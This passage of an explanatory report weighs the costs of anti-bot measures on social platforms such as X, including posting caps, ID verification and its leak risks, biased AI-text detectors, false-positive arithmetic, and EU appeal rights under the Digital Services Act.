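The 2023 changes also ended a free tool that gave researchers about 10 million tweets a month, according to Reuters reporter Dang. At X's current price of half a cent per post read, the same amount would cost $50,000 a month. In a survey that September, 167 researchers reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. These figures don't measure the share of all research affected, because people whose projects were in trouble had more reason to respond.

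One former employee told Dang that Twitter closed the tool because it urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs, so stopping bots was not the only motive. The closure made bots harder to study. Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, told Columbia Journalism Review that Botometer, the bot-scoring program that Hickey and colleagues used on X, was "effectively defunct". Tim Weninger, an engineering professor at Notre Dame, said his team was "flying blind" as it tried to track China-linked operations. The lack of affordable data also helps explain why nobody outside X has measured whether its 2026 cap works.

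### People who can't verify and people who won't

A verification requirement can exclude someone permanently, whereas a cap affects people only until their allowance renews. About 800 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population, have no official proof of identity, according to World Bank figures in Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. Many of them are children whose births nobody registered, so the share among likely social media users is smaller. A check that relies on digital ID would exclude far more people. *Global Progress in Identification*, from the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP), reports that 2.9 billion people have no ID they can use online, and that exclusion falls disproportionately on women, rural communities and people with less education.

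Some people lack the documents an ID check requires. According to the EFF, 43% of transgender Americans lack ID that correctly shows their name or gender, so an ID check may reveal that they are transgender. Disabled people are also less likely to have a current driving licence. The EFF was writing about age checks, but ID checks meant to prevent spam would exclude the same people.

Other users have suitable ID but good reasons to keep it from a platform. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-identity rules may deter bots but endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers. Democracy Without Borders reports that Turkey's justice minister, Akın Gürlek, has said the government will propose a law requiring a national ID number to use social media. Platforms would have to remove unregistered accounts. Gürlek cited crime and personal insults, not bots, but a government can also demand ID records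 that a platform stores to keep bots out and use them to identify its critics.

A verified-human tier is less restrictive than mandatory verification because unverified people can still post. A dissident limited to 50 posts a day can still say a good deal, but the greater danger may be that few people see those posts. Schroeder and colleagues expect that, as AI posts fill feeds, readers and ranking systems may rely more on badges and follower counts, which would favour celebrities and politicians over ordinary people.

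### Leaked documents

People who hand over a document have to trust every company that stores it. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had broken into the systems of one of its customer-service contractors. In *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), Discord estimates that the breach may have exposed the government-ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had the photos because it reviewed appeals about users' ages, so the people at risk were those who had appealed.

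Companies that specialise in identity checks have had security lapses too. 404 Media found that AU10TIX, which verifies users of X, TikTok and Uber, left administrator credentials online for more than a year. Hackers could have used them to reach photos of faces and driving licences.

In June 2026, *One Million Passports Leaked Online* (Schneier, 2026) described the leak of almost a million passports from a system that checked the ID of customers at cannabis dispensaries. Schneier, a security expert, argued that a low-value check had put a high-value document at risk. Using a passport to decide whether someone may post 50 or 500 times a day is also a low-value check.

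*88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* (Paganini, 2026) reports 88 breaches since 2011, 37 of them since January 2024. In 41 cases, the leak included the documents, selfies or fingerprints themselves. The count comes from Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software and benefits when people worry about leaks. It also doesn't show how many identity checks took place without a leak. Still, people whose selfies leak can't change their faces the way they could change a leaked password.

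### People who write with AI help

Someone may use a language model to translate a post, correct their English, or, if typing is painful, turn notes into sentences. Schroeder and colleagues accept that such tools could help more people take part in public life if users disclose them. When a platform demotes AI-written text, fewer people see these users' posts. Its detector may also flag people who used no AI.

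In the best-known study, from 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on essays by non-native speakers for the TOEFL English exam. The detectors classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but were almost perfectly accurate on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

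The likely reason is that the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a limited vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more. Second-language writers could therefore avoid false accusations by having ChatGPT revise their work. The detectors were also easy to evade deliberately. After ChatGPT rewrote its own college application essays in more literary language, the highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%.

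These detectors are old, and *Style as a Confound* (2026) cautions that subject matter or personal habits may explain some of the difference between groups. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software, responded to the 2023 study by reporting that false-positive rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words. Most social media posts are far shorter than that. The same paper notes that people and detectors may also mistake autistic people's writing for AI, though the evidence it cites is anecdotal.

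An error rate that is low on average can be much higher for a small group. Pangram estimates one false positive in 10,000 human texts. If second-language writers produced a tenth of those texts and accounted for all the false positives, their rate would be one in 1,000.

### When 1% means 950,000 people

Even an unbiased test can wrongly flag a large number of people. Take a platform with 100 million accounts, of which 5% are bots. Its test catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 1% of the people:

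- 5,000,000 bots × 0.90 = 4,500,000 bots flagged
- 95,000,000 people × 0.01 = 950,000 people flagged

The test correctly classifies 99% of people, but about 17% of the accounts it flags (950,000 of 5.45 million) belong to people. It also misses 500,000 bots.

The share of flagged accounts that belong to people rises as the platform removes bots. Suppose the platform removes the 4.5 million bots, restores the people's accounts, and runs an equally accurate test with new clues. The second test catches 450,000 of the remaining bots and again flags 950,000 people, who now make up 68% of the flagged accounts. A threshold that was acceptable when bots were common may be far too strict once most of them are gone.

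False alarms also accumulate when the test is repeated. If the platform ran it every month and its errors were independent, about 11% of people (1 − 0.99¹²) would have at least one false alarm a year. In practice the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, because someone who posts quickly or writes in short, plain sentences will do so next month too. False alarms would then affect fewer people, but each of them much more often.

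The harm depends on what the platform does after it flags someone. If it asks for a one-minute liveness check, the 950,000 people lose about 16,000 hours in total, but for most of them the check is a minor nuisance. If it suspends them, some lose customers, friends or an audience they took years to build. A platform can therefore tolerate more false positives when the consequence is mild and easy to reverse.

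### Explanations and appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to an explanation and an appeal. Article 17 requires a platform that removes or demotes a post or suspends an account for breaking its rules to explain which rule it applied, what facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms, except most small companies, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision and not to resolve them by software alone. Article 21 also lets users take the dispute to an independent body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

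X's advice to "try again later" would fall well short of the explanation Article 17 requires, but it is less clear whether the article applies when X refuses a 51st post. X could argue that it is enforcing a technical limit, not judging what the user wrote. Article 17 is much more likely to cover a suspension for suspected automation.

Article 17 also makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so that platforms don't have to write to every spammer. A shopkeeper whom the platform has mistaken for a spammer may therefore get no explanation, despite needing one more than most. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that companies promptly disclose when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic activity. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach*, reports that X updated its "Under the Hood" performance report in September to help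 users understand restrictions on their posts. As with X's explained AI labels, this detail can also help bot operators.

Having people review appeals is expensive. At five minutes each, 950,000 appeals would take about 79,000 hours, or a year's work for 40 people. Bots can appeal too, since a language model can write a plausible complaint for a fraction of a cent. If all 5.45 million flagged accounts appealed, reviewing them would be a year's work for about 227 people.

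Reviewers will also make mistakes. If they restored 95% of the people and 10% of the bots, 902,500 people would get their accounts back, along with 450,000 bots. In practice, fewer bots would probably return, because an operator can replace a ten-cent account faster than it can win an appeal. Operators would concentrate their appeals on accounts with followers, which are expensive to replace and can do more damage.

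### Exemptions, older accounts and private checks

An exemption for emergency and public services gives little to abusers, because there are relatively few such services and a platform can have a person check each one. The main danger is that someone could hijack an exempt account and send unlimited false warnings, so these accounts need strong security. Platforms also need to register them before a disaster, which X failed to do for NERV. The 2023 wording covered publicly owned services, but NERV is a private company's app, and a volunteer's translation bot might not qualify under either description.

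Raising the limit as an account gets older would spare established users, but newcomers would have to wait, including people who join during an emergency. The cost to an operator depends on when the platform finds its accounts. Suppose the higher limit starts after 90 days. If X removed ten-cent accounts at a constant rate, with the average life of 16 days estimated earlier, only about 0.36% would survive that long, and each survivor would cost

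$0.10 / 0.0036 ≈ $28.

But if X's removals followed the pattern of the Zurich accounts on Reddit, 38% would survive, and each surviving account would cost only about 26 cents ($0.10 / 0.38). An account's age is therefore useful evidence only if the platform keeps looking for bots among its older accounts.

Private checks reduce the risk of leaks. Fortune (2026) reports that Discord now lets users prove their age with a video selfie and promises that the face scan never leaves their device. But as with Face ID, the platform can't tell whether the same person has verified other accounts, and it has to trust software on a device that an operator may control. The private per-person limits described earlier can prevent duplicates, but they don't help someone who has no document to show the issuer.

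Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people post anonymously after verification, with periodic checks to catch hijacked accounts. That would hide a dissident's identity from other users and, with a well-designed credential, from the platform. But at each new check, some users may lack the right phone or document.

### How the costs compare

| Measure | Who bears the cost | How long it lasts |
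|---|---|---|
| Per-account cap | Live commentators and useful bots without an exemption | Until the allowance renews |
| Verification | People without suitable ID, people who need anonymity and victims of leaks | As long as the rule applies; a leaked document or face scan can cause harm for years |
| Bot or AI label | Wrongly labelled people, and honest users of AI whom readers trust less | Until the platform corrects it, though the damage to a reputation may last longer |

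A posting cap probably inconveniences more people than a leak of verification data would harm, but the harm to each is usually much smaller. A cap also treats everyone alike, so a platform can enforce it without accusing anybody of being a bot. Labels burden people least when operators label their own bots, because a platform that uses a detector can mislabel people as bots.

The measures also affect one another. If the free limit is 50 posts a day, the football fan has to stop, pay or verify. At 500, she could finish the match without doing any of these, and far fewer people would need to hand over a document. The higher limit would also help the operator in the earlier example who publishes 10,000 posts a day. The operator would need 20 ten-cent accounts instead of 200, which would save $1.80 a day and make the operation harder to detect. But while accounts remain so cheap, the lower limit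 burdens a heavy human poster far more than the operator.
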